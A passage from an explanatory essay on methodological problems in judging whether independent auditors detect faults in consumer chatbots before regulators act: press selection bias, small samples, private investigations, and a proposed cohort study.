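These cases are famous partly because the audits worked. Non-profits and newsrooms publicise what they find, while a regulator that quietly gets a company to fix something may never announce it, and this distorts any count of who was first. Suppose auditors are first to find 40 faults and regulators are first to find 60. If the press covers 30 of the auditors' cases and 15 of the regulators', a reader will conclude that auditors are first two thirds of the time, when the true share is 40%.

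Five products would also be too few to estimate how often auditors find problems before regulators act. Auditors were first in three of the five, if Kumma is counted in their favor. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

New York's chatbot also shows that finding a problem first may achieve little. If no regulator ever acts, the audit counts as first whatever its effect. Grouping such cases with Bing Chat's would make auditors look effective when the explanation might be that nobody enforces the rules. Some audits also find nothing wrong, or raise a false alarm, and are soon forgotten.

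Comparing public dates slightly favours auditors, because regulators often investigate in private and their first public act can come months after they open a file. The Commission may have been looking at Bing before October 2023 without outsiders knowing. Auditors also work in private before publishing, but for less time in the case that can be checked. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics began collecting answers on August 21, 2023, and published their first findings about six weeks later. A five-month lead in public announcements could therefore reflect a much smaller lead in knowledge, or none.

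For a fairer count, researchers could list every consumer chatbot launched in a given year, including those that never made the news, and follow each one for three years. They would record the first user complaint, audit, lawsuit and regulatory act, including cases where none had happened yet. Freedom-of-information requests could show when some of the regulators had actually started work. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that outside auditors can be months ahead of regulators on faults that show up in a quick test, and that people who have already been hurt may be the first to warn of slower harms.
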